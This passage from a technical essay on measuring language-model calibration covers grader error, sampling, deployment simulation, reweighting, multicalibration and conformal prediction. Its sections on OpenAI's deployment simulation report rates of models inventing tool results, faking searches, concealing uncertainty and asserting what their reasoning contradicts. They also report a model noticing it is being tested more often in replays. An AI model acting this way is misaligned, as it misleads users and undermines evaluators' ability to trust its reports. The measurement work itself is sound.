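The sample also has to be fairly large. With 100 answers at 80% confidence, chance alone can move measured accuracy by about 8 points either way. Chance also inflates the ECE, which counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of about 3 points in a bin of that size and confidence. High confidence levels need the most answers. In 100 answers at 99% confidence, a calibrated model makes one error on average, and the same model with an ask ratio of 3 makes about three, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. In 1,000 answers, the expected error counts are 10 and 29.

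### Answers that users check

User feedback takes less work to collect than grades on a random sample, but users choose which answers to check. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Users check half of the 100 wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Of the 95 answers they check, 45 are right, or 47%, although the model's accuracy is 90%. Users are 10 times as likely to check a wrong answer as a right one, so the formula for the ask ratio gives the same figure with r = 10. Conversations that users flag as wrong are an extreme case of this selection bias.

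Medical researchers call the problem verification bias. They measure the quality of a quick test by comparing it with a more reliable one, the gold standard, which may be expensive or unpleasant. As *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains, patients with a positive quick test are more likely to get the gold-standard test as well. Suppose 1,000 people take a quick test:

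| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test positive | 80 | 90 |
| Quick test negative | 20 | 810 |

The test detects 80% of the ill people and clears 90% of the healthy ones. Suppose doctors verify all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones, which adds 2 ill people and 81 healthy ones. Among the people they verified, the test seems to detect 98% of the ill and clear only 47% of the healthy. Researchers can correct this by counting each verified negative result 10 times.

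The correction works because the doctors used only the test result to decide which patients to verify. Statisticians call the unverified results in this case "missing at random". If the doctors also relied on something they did not record, the results are "missing not at random", and the correction fails for the same reason as in Zadrozny's drug study example.

Feedback on a chatbot's answers works the same way. The checked answers give the correct calibration curve only if users choose them by the model's confidence alone, but users probably also check answers that conflict with something they know. The evaluator can instead grade a random sample of the answers that nobody checked. In the example, 855 of the 905 unchecked answers are right. Adding the 45 right answers among the checked ones gives 900 out of 1,000, which is the true accuracy of 90%.

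### Graders that make mistakes

Evaluators usually need another language model to grade thousands of answers, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers. If e is the true error rate, the share of answers it flags is

0.80 × e + 0.05 × (1 − e)

If the grader flags 12% of answers, the true error rate is

e = (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%

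This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models.

The evaluator has to estimate the 80% and the 5% by having people grade some of the same answers, and these estimates are often the weakest part of the calculation. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, 10,000 machine grades with human grades for 100 wrong and 100 right answers give a margin of error of about 5.3 points. Random variation in the machine grades accounts for less than 1 point of that. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 5%, because most answers are right. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the human grades between right and wrong answers. In this example, using the same 200 human grades on 168 right answers and 32 wrong ones would reduce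 the margin to about 4.4 points.

False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that they cause most of the bias when a language model looks for rare content. OpenAI's grader flagged 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on ChatGPT prompts as errors. If the grader caught 80% of errors but also flagged 4% of correct claims, the true error rate would be about 0.7%.

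Grading errors also distort a calibration curve. The table shows how a perfectly calibrated model would look to the grader that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers:

| Model's confidence | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% |

The model seems underconfident below 80% and overconfident above it. An evaluator can undo this by correcting for grading error separately at each confidence level. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this requires estimating only the average grading error in each bin, which is much easier than identifying the individual grades that are wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) traces the error that remains after the correction to the choice of bins, random variation in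 the sample and mistakes in the graders' estimated error rates.

A grader may also make more errors on answers at some confidence levels than at others. If the model and the grader learned the same misconception, the model will state it confidently and the grader will mark it correct. The evaluator would then need separate human grades for high-confidence answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. The correction divides by a number, 0.75 in the example, that measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. If that number is only 0.1, a mistake of 1 point in the estimated false-alarm rate can move the corrected error rate by almost 10 points. On biology questions from the test set MMLU-Pro, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on this measure for answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09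 for answers from another, Gemma 3 12B. An evaluator who assumes that a grader is equally good on both models can conclude with apparent certainty that the less accurate model is better, as happened in Fiedler's case study.

Lee and colleagues prove that human grades from one pool of questions can correct machine grades on another, but only if the machine grader's two error rates are the same on both. Fiedler's results make that a risky assumption. A grader might catch nearly every wrong date on a curated test set but miss many errors in live medical advice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 pairs of comments on scientific papers and used them to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

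Human graders make mistakes too. If 5% of answers are wrong, and graders catch 90% of the errors but wrongly flag 3% of the right answers, they will report an error rate of about 7.4%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the same correction works for human graders, but the evaluator needs an even more reliable source to estimate their error rates. Grading more answers reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias.

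### Combining human and machine grades

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use an unreliable grader. People grade a small random sample of answers, and the machine grades that sample and a much larger one. The estimated error rate is

errors found by people + λ × (share the machine flags in the large sample − share it flags in the small one)

where λ is a number that sets how much the machine's grades count. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates the method with 100 human grades and 5,000 machine grades. Suppose people find 8 errors in the 100 answers, while the machine flags 10 of the same answers and 12% of the other 5,000. The small sample probably contained slightly fewer errors than usual, so the estimate should be higher than 8%. With λ = 0.6, it is

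8% + 0.6 × (12% − 10%) = 9.2%

According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's grades are biased. A machine that flags too many answers does so in both samples, and the subtraction removes the excess. The machine's quality affects only how much human work it saves. If it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers, the best λ is about 0.6, and the margin of error falls from 5.7 points with human grades alone to 4.3 points. Without the machine, people would have to grade almost 180 answers to get the same margin.

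In Fiedler's simulations, this method worked better with weak graders than the Rogan–Gladen correction did. But it requires new human grades for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the human-graded answers come from a different pool. For live calibration, people must therefore grade a random sample of answers from live traffic, with enough at each confidence level.

A random sample contains few questions on rare topics. Suppose 2% of queries are about law, and the model is right on 80% of these and 95% of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 queries contains about 20 legal ones, so the margin of error for law is about 18 points. In stratified sampling, the evaluator decides in advance how many queries to draw from each topic. With 200 legal queries and 800 others, the margin for law falls to about 6 points, and the margin for overall accuracy rises only from 1.4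 to 1.5 points.

The evaluator must then weight each topic by its share of traffic. A simple average over the 1,000 answers would give an accuracy of 92% instead of the weighted 94.7%, because legal questions are ten times as common in the sample as in traffic. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines stratified sampling with machine grades and reports considerably smaller margins of error than either human grades alone or the unstratified method. Evaluators can also stratify by confidence to grade enough answers at confidence levels the model seldom uses.

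### Replaying conversations with a new model

Random sampling can measure a model only after people have started using it. OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation to estimate a model's behaviour before release, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
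2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model and use it to measure how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's live conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million conversations with four of the company's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, false claims about using tools, and concealing uncertainty. None of these is a measure of calibration, but the paper notes that the method could be applied to any property of a model in use. A developer could replay conversations with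 a new model, record its confidence in its answers, grade those answers and draw a calibration curve before release.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the main test. The team publicly registered the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use these new forecasts, which the outcomes could not have influenced but which were not pre-release predictions. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

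Across all these releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was therefore 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows the rates per 100,000 responses for four kinds of misbehaviour that involve false or overstated claims:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
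| States as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The developer correctly forecast a threefold increase in invented tool results, but its forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21. For the two behaviours most closely related to calibration, shown in the first two rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the forecasts.

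### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI also has challenge sets for nine kinds of disallowed content, built from prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These sets can help predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common in the next model. In 27 comparisons across three releases, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the challenge sets 16 times. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right 12 times and the challenge sets 7 times.

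The researchers converted challenge-set results into rates for GPT-5.4 by fitting a line through the results for three earlier models. Deployment simulation came closer to the true rate than these estimates did in six of the nine categories. The overall advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the challenge-set estimates after seeing the outcomes. Still, the result supports the idea that a random sample of ordinary questions is a better guide to live use than a collection of difficult ones.

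Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was a much stronger baseline. Deployment simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasises these categories because large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change a lot.

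To find out why the forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations, where the users' questions were the right ones and any errors had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. The rates in GPT-5.4's replayed answers to GPT-5.2 users and to its own users never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the change in what users asked between these two releases mattered less than technical flaws in the simulation. A factor of 2.5 could still be serious for calibration. If a model's error rate rises from 4% to 10% while its confidence stays at 96%, the model becomes 6 points overconfident.

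### The forecast for GPT-5.6

OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's past conversations, using both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to generate new responses. Comparing two simulations removes errors that affect both equally. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often.

A 10% change is small compared with this method's error. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median rate of misaligned behaviour was off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is reliable only if nearly all of that error is the same for both models. OpenAI also used a statistical test with a 10% false alarm rate and did not correct for testing several behaviours. If it tested 10 behaviours and none had changed, the test would, on average, flag one as changed. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts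 for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

### WildChat as a substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers, who can't replay private conversations, can use public ones. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) contains a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected from people who agreed to share them anonymously in exchange for free access.

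Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can therefore at least distinguish common problems from rare ones, even with conversations that are two or three years old.

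WildChat is much less useful for forecasting the behaviours closest to calibration. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours related to longer tasks and tool use as for the others. These six include concealed uncertainty and fabricated facts. WildChat contains few long or tool-based tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

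Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A calibration study would avoid this problem, because the grader needs only the answer, the model's stated confidence and the facts.

### Who and what the samples leave out

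A random sample of live traffic represents only the conversations that a company is allowed to use. OpenAI analyses only users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, requests through the API and conversations with attached files. People may use temporary chats for sensitive questions about health or money, and may attach contracts they want explained. If the model is less accurate on such questions, it could look well calibrated to the developer and still be overconfident in the excluded conversations.

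Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions, but news events and school terms also change what people ask. The team had sampled from a long period to cover many situations, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. If developers know how the mix of questions has changed, they can reweight the old ones.

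Another problem with replaying questions about current events is that a new model with web search can find fact-checks published after the user asked. The chatbots that Full Fact retested after publishing its articles could also find such fact-checks. The developer would have to limit the search to pages from before the question.

The new model may also detect that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so it apparently could not tell them apart. In 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, and the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. The comparison isn't exact, because several different models produced the original conversations. Still, a model that suspects a test might express more doubt than it does with real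 users.

Even a perfect replay uses questions people asked the old model, and people change their questions when the model changes. The replayed conversations also contain the old model's answers, and the user's last message may be a complaint about one of them. With the new model, that user might have had no reason to complain, or might have moved on to something harder. If users hear that the new model is better and bring it harder questions, it may become overconfident even though it looked calibrated in the replay, and only a new random sample after release would reveal this.

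## Estimating reliability by reweighting, and what stays unknown

Privacy rules, cost or a shortage of qualified graders may prevent a company from grading more than a few live answers. But the company usually has a test set with graded answers and a log of ungraded live questions. An evaluator can combine the two to estimate how reliable the model is for its users, as long as the log records every relevant difference between the test questions and the live ones.

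### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes a test set resemble live traffic by counting some of its questions more than others. The weight of a question x is

w(x) = share of live traffic that is like x ÷ share of the test set that is like x

The model in the earlier example gives every answer with 80% confidence and is right on 90% of settled facts and 70% of breaking news. A test set has 500 questions of each kind, but 20% of users' questions are about settled facts and 80% are about breaking news. Each kind's weight is its share of users' questions divided by its share of the test set, which is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 for settled facts and 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 for breaking news.

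| | Test answers | Right | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled facts | 500 | 450 | 0.4 | 200 | 180 |
| Breaking news | 500 | 350 | 1.6 | 800 | 560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | – | 1,000 | 740 |

The weighted accuracy is 74%, so the model is 6 points overconfident in live use. If a model's confidence varies, the evaluator applies the same weights within each confidence bin to get a weighted calibration curve.

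Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because it relies more heavily on some of the answers. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as precise:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights = 1,000² ÷ (500 × 0.4² + 500 × 1.6²) = 735

After reweighting, the 1,000 graded answers have an effective sample size of about 735. If only 50 of the 1,000 test questions were about breaking news, each of those 50 would have a weight of 16, the effective sample size would drop to 78, and the margin of error would grow from about 3 points to 10.

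Reweighting can't help with kinds of question that are missing from the test set, but the evaluator can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a tenth of live questions are about topics missing from the test set, and weighted accuracy on the rest is 74%. Overall accuracy is then between 67%, if the model gets every question on the missing topics wrong, and 77%, if it gets them all right.

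### Estimating the weights

Counting topics works when there are only a few. To weight questions by many features at once, evaluators usually train a classifier to tell live questions from test questions, which doesn't require any graded live answers. If the training data has equal numbers of both, a question's weight is p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the question is live. In the example, 80% of live questions and 50% of test questions are about news, so the classifier would give a news question a probability of 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or 62%. The weight would again be 1.6.

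Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, proved that fitting a correction to weighted test answers is equivalent to fitting it to live answers if the weights are exact, the test set covers everything users ask, and the chance of a right answer to each input stays the same. They then tried this with estimated weights, using eight small language models that judged whether another model's answers were right and stated their confidence. They fitted a correction to each judge's confidence on one of eight tasks, such as mathematics or summarising, and applied it to another, for 448 combinations.

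They used two common corrections. Temperature scaling divides the log odds of every confidence by a single number, which moves overconfident confidences towards 50%. Platt scaling also adds a second number, which shifts all the log odds up or down. The average Brier score without correction was 0.414.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
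| Platt scaling from another task, with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 graded answers on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Weighting made no difference, because the tasks had almost no overlap. The classifier separated their questions nearly perfectly, so no question from the old task could stand in for one from the new task. Yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. If all the test questions are equally unlike live traffic, they get about the same weight and the effective sample size is high, so evaluators should check for overlap before they trust it. On artificial data in which Afrin and Shihab had made the tasks overlap, weighting did help, lowering the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

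A correction learned from 16 graded answers on the new task did best, but its lead over temperature scaling from another task, the fairest comparison, was small compared with the margins of error. The advantage may be clearer for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had better confidence to begin with, and Platt scaling from another task raised its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling from 16 answers on the new task lowered it by the same amount. But this result comes from one model, with only 24 test answers per task.

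Afrin and Shihab also tried Saerens and colleagues' procedure for adjusting to a new base rate. It worked on artificial data in which only the base rate had changed, but it made the Brier score worse in 49% of the real cases, where tasks differ in more than their share of right answers.

### The multicalibration algorithm

Reweighting requires a log of live questions, so a developer can't use it before release. Multicalibration, or calibration within many overlapping groups, can prepare a model for a range of possible mixes. In full, the algorithm outlined earlier has four steps:

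1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 5%.
2. For each group and confidence level, find the gap between confidence and accuracy. Multiply the square of the gap by the share of all answers that are in that group and at that level.
3. Take the combination with the largest result, and replace its confidence with its accuracy.
4. Repeat until all the results are below a chosen limit.

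Each correction lowers the Brier score by the number calculated in step 2, apart from small rounding effects, so the algorithm must eventually stop. Because groups overlap, correcting one can expose an error in another. Suppose a model answers everything with 80% confidence, and the groups are facts, news, English and Hindi. A quarter of the questions fall into each column of this table:

| | English facts | English news | Hindi facts | Hindi news |
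|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Confidence at the start | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After correcting news at 80% | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| After correcting English at 65% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| After correcting Hindi at 65% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| After correcting English at 80% | 85% | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| After correcting facts at 85% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 50% |
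| After correcting news at 85% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The first correction makes the model's confidence too low for English news, and the second fixes this. The first three corrections account for 90% of the total improvement in the Brier score. If the algorithm stopped there, the model would be calibrated on everything except English facts, where it would be 10 points underconfident.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied this approach to four small language models. Questions don't come with ready-made groups, so the team either clustered them by meaning or asked a language model yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a prompt was ambiguous. The basic algorithm tended to overfit, because a group at one confidence level may contain only a few answers. An improved version therefore corrects wider ranges of confidence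 at once and stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves. These are the average Brier scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects:

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.305 |
| Basic multicalibration | 0.252 |
| Simple scaling that ignores groups | 0.228 |
| Improved multicalibration | 0.225 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary calibration, but an average over all questions doesn't show what happens when users concentrate on one topic. On questions about security, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 39 points without correction, 19 with simple scaling and 15 with the improved algorithm. On law, it was about 10 points with simple scaling and 9 with the improved algorithm.

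In more recent work, Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning and achieved larger gains over topic groups alone. They also proved that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if those groups contain information about the model's errors that the existing groups lack. Both teams tested on held-out questions from the same question sets, not on live traffic.

### Universal adaptability

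*Universal adaptability*, by Kim, Kern and colleagues, explains why multicalibration helps with unseen traffic. A developer can estimate live accuracy by averaging the corrected confidence over live questions, without grades or weights. In the two-topic example, the corrected confidences are 90% for settled facts and 70% for breaking news. Their average over the live mix is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%, the same result as importance weighting.

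The general theorem starts from a family of possible weight functions, such as all those that a certain kind of classifier could produce. If the corrected confidence is multicalibrated for every function in the family, then for any new population

error of the average confidence ≤ error of the best weighting + α + Δ

Here α is the remaining multicalibration error, and Δ measures how far the family's best function is from the true weights. One correction learned before release can thus do nearly as well as separate weights for each later population. Like importance weighting, it assumes that the chance of a right answer to each input stays the same.

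The theorem covers overall averages, not calibration curves. Suppose a model states 50% confidence on half of its news questions and 90% on the other half, but is right on 70% of each half. Its average confidence is exactly right, which satisfies the condition that Kim and colleagues need, yet both stated figures are 20 points off. Full multicalibration also requires the figures to be right at each confidence level. A theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* shows that this stronger property also carries over to some extent when the mix of inputs changes. *HappyMap* (2023) extends Kim and colleagues' theorem from averages to individual predictions and estimates of their uncertainty.

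Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys with about 20,000 people each. They used one survey to predict how many people in the other would die within 15 years. The people in the first survey were older on average, and 27.7% of them died, compared with 17.6% in the second.

| Method | Error overall (points) | Error for ages 18–24 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first survey's death rate | 10.1 | 1.6 |
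| Importance weighting | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary prediction model | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Multicalibrated prediction model | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Overall, the multicalibrated model did better than weighting, but not in every group. The ordinary model was nearly as good overall, but it badly overestimated deaths among young adults, of whom only 2.2% died.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used opt-in online interviews to estimate how many people in a higher-quality survey had voted, and artificially exaggerated the differences between the two groups. Multicalibration with decision trees had small errors when the differences also followed a decision tree, but considerable errors when they followed a smooth formula. A developer preparing for unknown traffic therefore has to guess which kinds of change are likely, though not which specific change will happen.

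### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and a larger set means more uncertainty. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a simple version that works with any model. For multiple-choice questions, it could go like this:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers that the model was not trained on. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
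2. Sort the scores and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, include every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though its sets will then be large. Formally, the 100 questions must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

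The guarantee is an average over all questions. The sets could contain the right answer for 97% of settled facts and 83% of breaking news, which averages 90% on a balanced test set but 86% on the users' mix of questions. To restore 90%, the evaluator multiplies each score's share in the ranking by its importance weight. Surprising news answers then count for more, so the cutoff rises and the sets grow. The method treats the new question as having the worst possible score. If that question's weight is more than a tenth of the total, the set includes every option, which is a sign to the user that the test set has too few similar questions.

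*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tested weighting on medical answers, calibrating on easy questions and testing on harder ones. Without weights, the method's coverage was too low or too high in some groups. With weights from a small classifier, coverage moved closer to the target. But the researchers had separated easy from hard questions by a consistency score, and the classifier's inputs included summaries of such scores. When users choose the questions, a classifier's inputs may not capture the reasons for their choices.

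### Guarantees for selected cases

A guarantee that holds on average can fail for the cases people care about. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) cite a drug discovery example in which prediction sets were supposed to miss the true outcome 1% of the time, but missed it more than 30% of the time among compounds that the method predicted to be active. For instance, if there are 10 misses among 1,000 compounds, and nine of them are among the 30 compounds that look active, scientists who follow up only those 30 will be using predictions that are wrong 30% of the time. Errors concentrate there because the model's mistakes make some inactive compounds look active.

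Jin and Ren therefore require the sets to be right 90% of the time among the selected cases. To do this, they compare a selected case only with calibration cases that would have been selected in its place. Suppose a company sends the ten least confident answers in each batch to a doctor for review. For each calibration question, the evaluator checks whether its answer would have been among the ten if it had replaced the answer under review. The questions that pass form a reference set, and the evaluator calculates the cutoff from their scores alone.

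The method works for complicated selection rules if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable before selection. The rule must also depend only on data that the evaluator has, and reordering the calibration cases must not change its result. A company's own rules for showing, flagging or reviewing answers can meet these conditions if the calibration questions are a random sample of live traffic. Users' decisions to ask do not meet them, because nobody can check whether a user would have asked a given test question.

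A company may also want to promise two things at once, such as answering at least half of all live questions and getting no more than 10% of those answers wrong. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study when a company can guarantee this from graded test answers and ungraded live questions. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method could issue a guarantee in 583 when given the exact weights, but in only eight when it had to estimate them. None of these guarantees was false. Weighted conformal prediction, which doesn't guarantee both promises, clearly broke them in 40 settings. In a test on real data with live questions about news articles, the method issued no guarantee.

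### Selection that weights can't remove

The weights in all these methods depend on what an evaluator can see. In the harbour bridge example, all the test cases look alike and get the same weight, so the weighted accuracy stays at 90%, although only 75% of live answers are right. More detailed features would help only if they included some of what the user knew, such as a photo of the barrier.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the problem can't be solved with ungraded live data unless we make further assumptions. In their example, a model's live answers are right 25% of the time in one possible world and 75% of the time in another, but the questions and the model's scores are the same in both. A method that uses only this data must report the same confidence in both worlds, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

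An evaluator can instead assume a limit on the ask ratio and calculate a range. If c is the accuracy at some confidence level on the test set and the ask ratio is between 1/L and L, the accuracy in live use is between

c ÷ (c + L(1 − c)) and c ÷ (c + (1 − c) ÷ L)

For a calibrated model, this gives:

| Confidence | Ask ratio between 2/3 and 1.5 | Between 1/2 and 2 | Between 1/3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
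| 60% | 50–69% | 43–75% | 33–82% |
| 80% | 73–86% | 67–89% | 57–92% |
| 90% | 86–93% | 82–95% | 75–96% |
| 99% | 98.5–99.3% | 98.0–99.5% | 97.1–99.7% |

If the ask ratio is between 1/2 and 2, answers given with 90% confidence are right between 82% and 95% of the time. The evaluator can also start from the accuracy a decision requires and find the largest acceptable ask ratio. If a company needs answers with 90% confidence to be right at least 80% of the time, the ask ratio can be as high as 2.25, which lowers the odds of a right answer from 9:1 to 4:1.

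Reweighting can be combined with bounds. In the two-topic example, reweighting gives an accuracy of 74%. If users may also select within each topic, with an ask ratio between 1/2 and 2, accuracy is between 54% and 82% on breaking news and between 82% and 95% on settled facts. For the live mix, it is between 59% and 85%. These bounds depend on the assumed range for the ask ratio, which neither test results nor ungraded traffic can confirm.

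### Narrowing the range

A small random audit can narrow the range for accuracy. Suppose an evaluator grades 100 randomly chosen live answers given with 90% confidence and finds 85 right. Allowing for chance, the true accuracy is probably between 77% and 91%, which means an ask ratio between about 0.9 and 2.7. Combined with the assumed limit of 2, this narrows the range for accuracy from 82–95% to 82–91%. With 340 right out of 400, the audit alone would give 81–88%. An audit can also show that the assumed limit was wrong. In the bridge example, a random sample of 200 answers would have about 150 right, which would put the ask ratio above 2.

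If the ask ratio is similar at different confidence levels, an audit at one level also helps estimate accuracy at others. For example, if 85% of answers given at 90% confidence are right, the best estimate of the ask ratio is about 1.6. With the same ratio, accuracy at 99% confidence would be 98.4%, which is hard to measure directly because so few answers are wrong. But the ask ratio may well differ between levels, since users may have different reasons to ask about things the model is sure of.

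A few graded answers are more useful for improving a model's confidence than for proving that it is bad. Afrin and Shihab also designed a test that rejects a borrowed correction only when the data proves it unfit. In simulations with 1,024 graded answers from the new task, the test detected 13% of the bad corrections, although 16 answers were enough to learn a better correction in most cases.

Asking users for their own estimate before they see the model's answer would narrow the range in another way, because it turns part of what they know into something visible. Take the earlier example of a model that is 80% confident in everything, and right on 93% of the questions people feel sure about and 60% of those they doubt. A developer could measure these two figures by giving test questions to volunteers and recording how sure they are. If 90% of live users then say that they are in doubt, the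 expected accuracy is

0.1 × 93% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%

Users may still have reasons for asking that their stated doubt doesn't capture, but the evaluator can now justify a narrower range for the ask ratio. If the ratio is between 1/1.2 and 1.2 among people who are equally sure, accuracy is between 59% and 67%. Without the users' estimates, an evaluator who allowed for ask ratios between 1/3 and 3 could conclude only that accuracy was between 57% and 92%.

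A developer with enough graded examples could also calibrate the model separately for users who are sure and users who are in doubt, as in the work on human-aligned calibration. The estimates would have to come from a random sample of users, and most of them would need to reply, because answers only from people with strong opinions would create a new selection problem. Volunteers may also judge their own doubt differently from people with a real question, so the evaluator would still need to check the result with a small audit of live answers.
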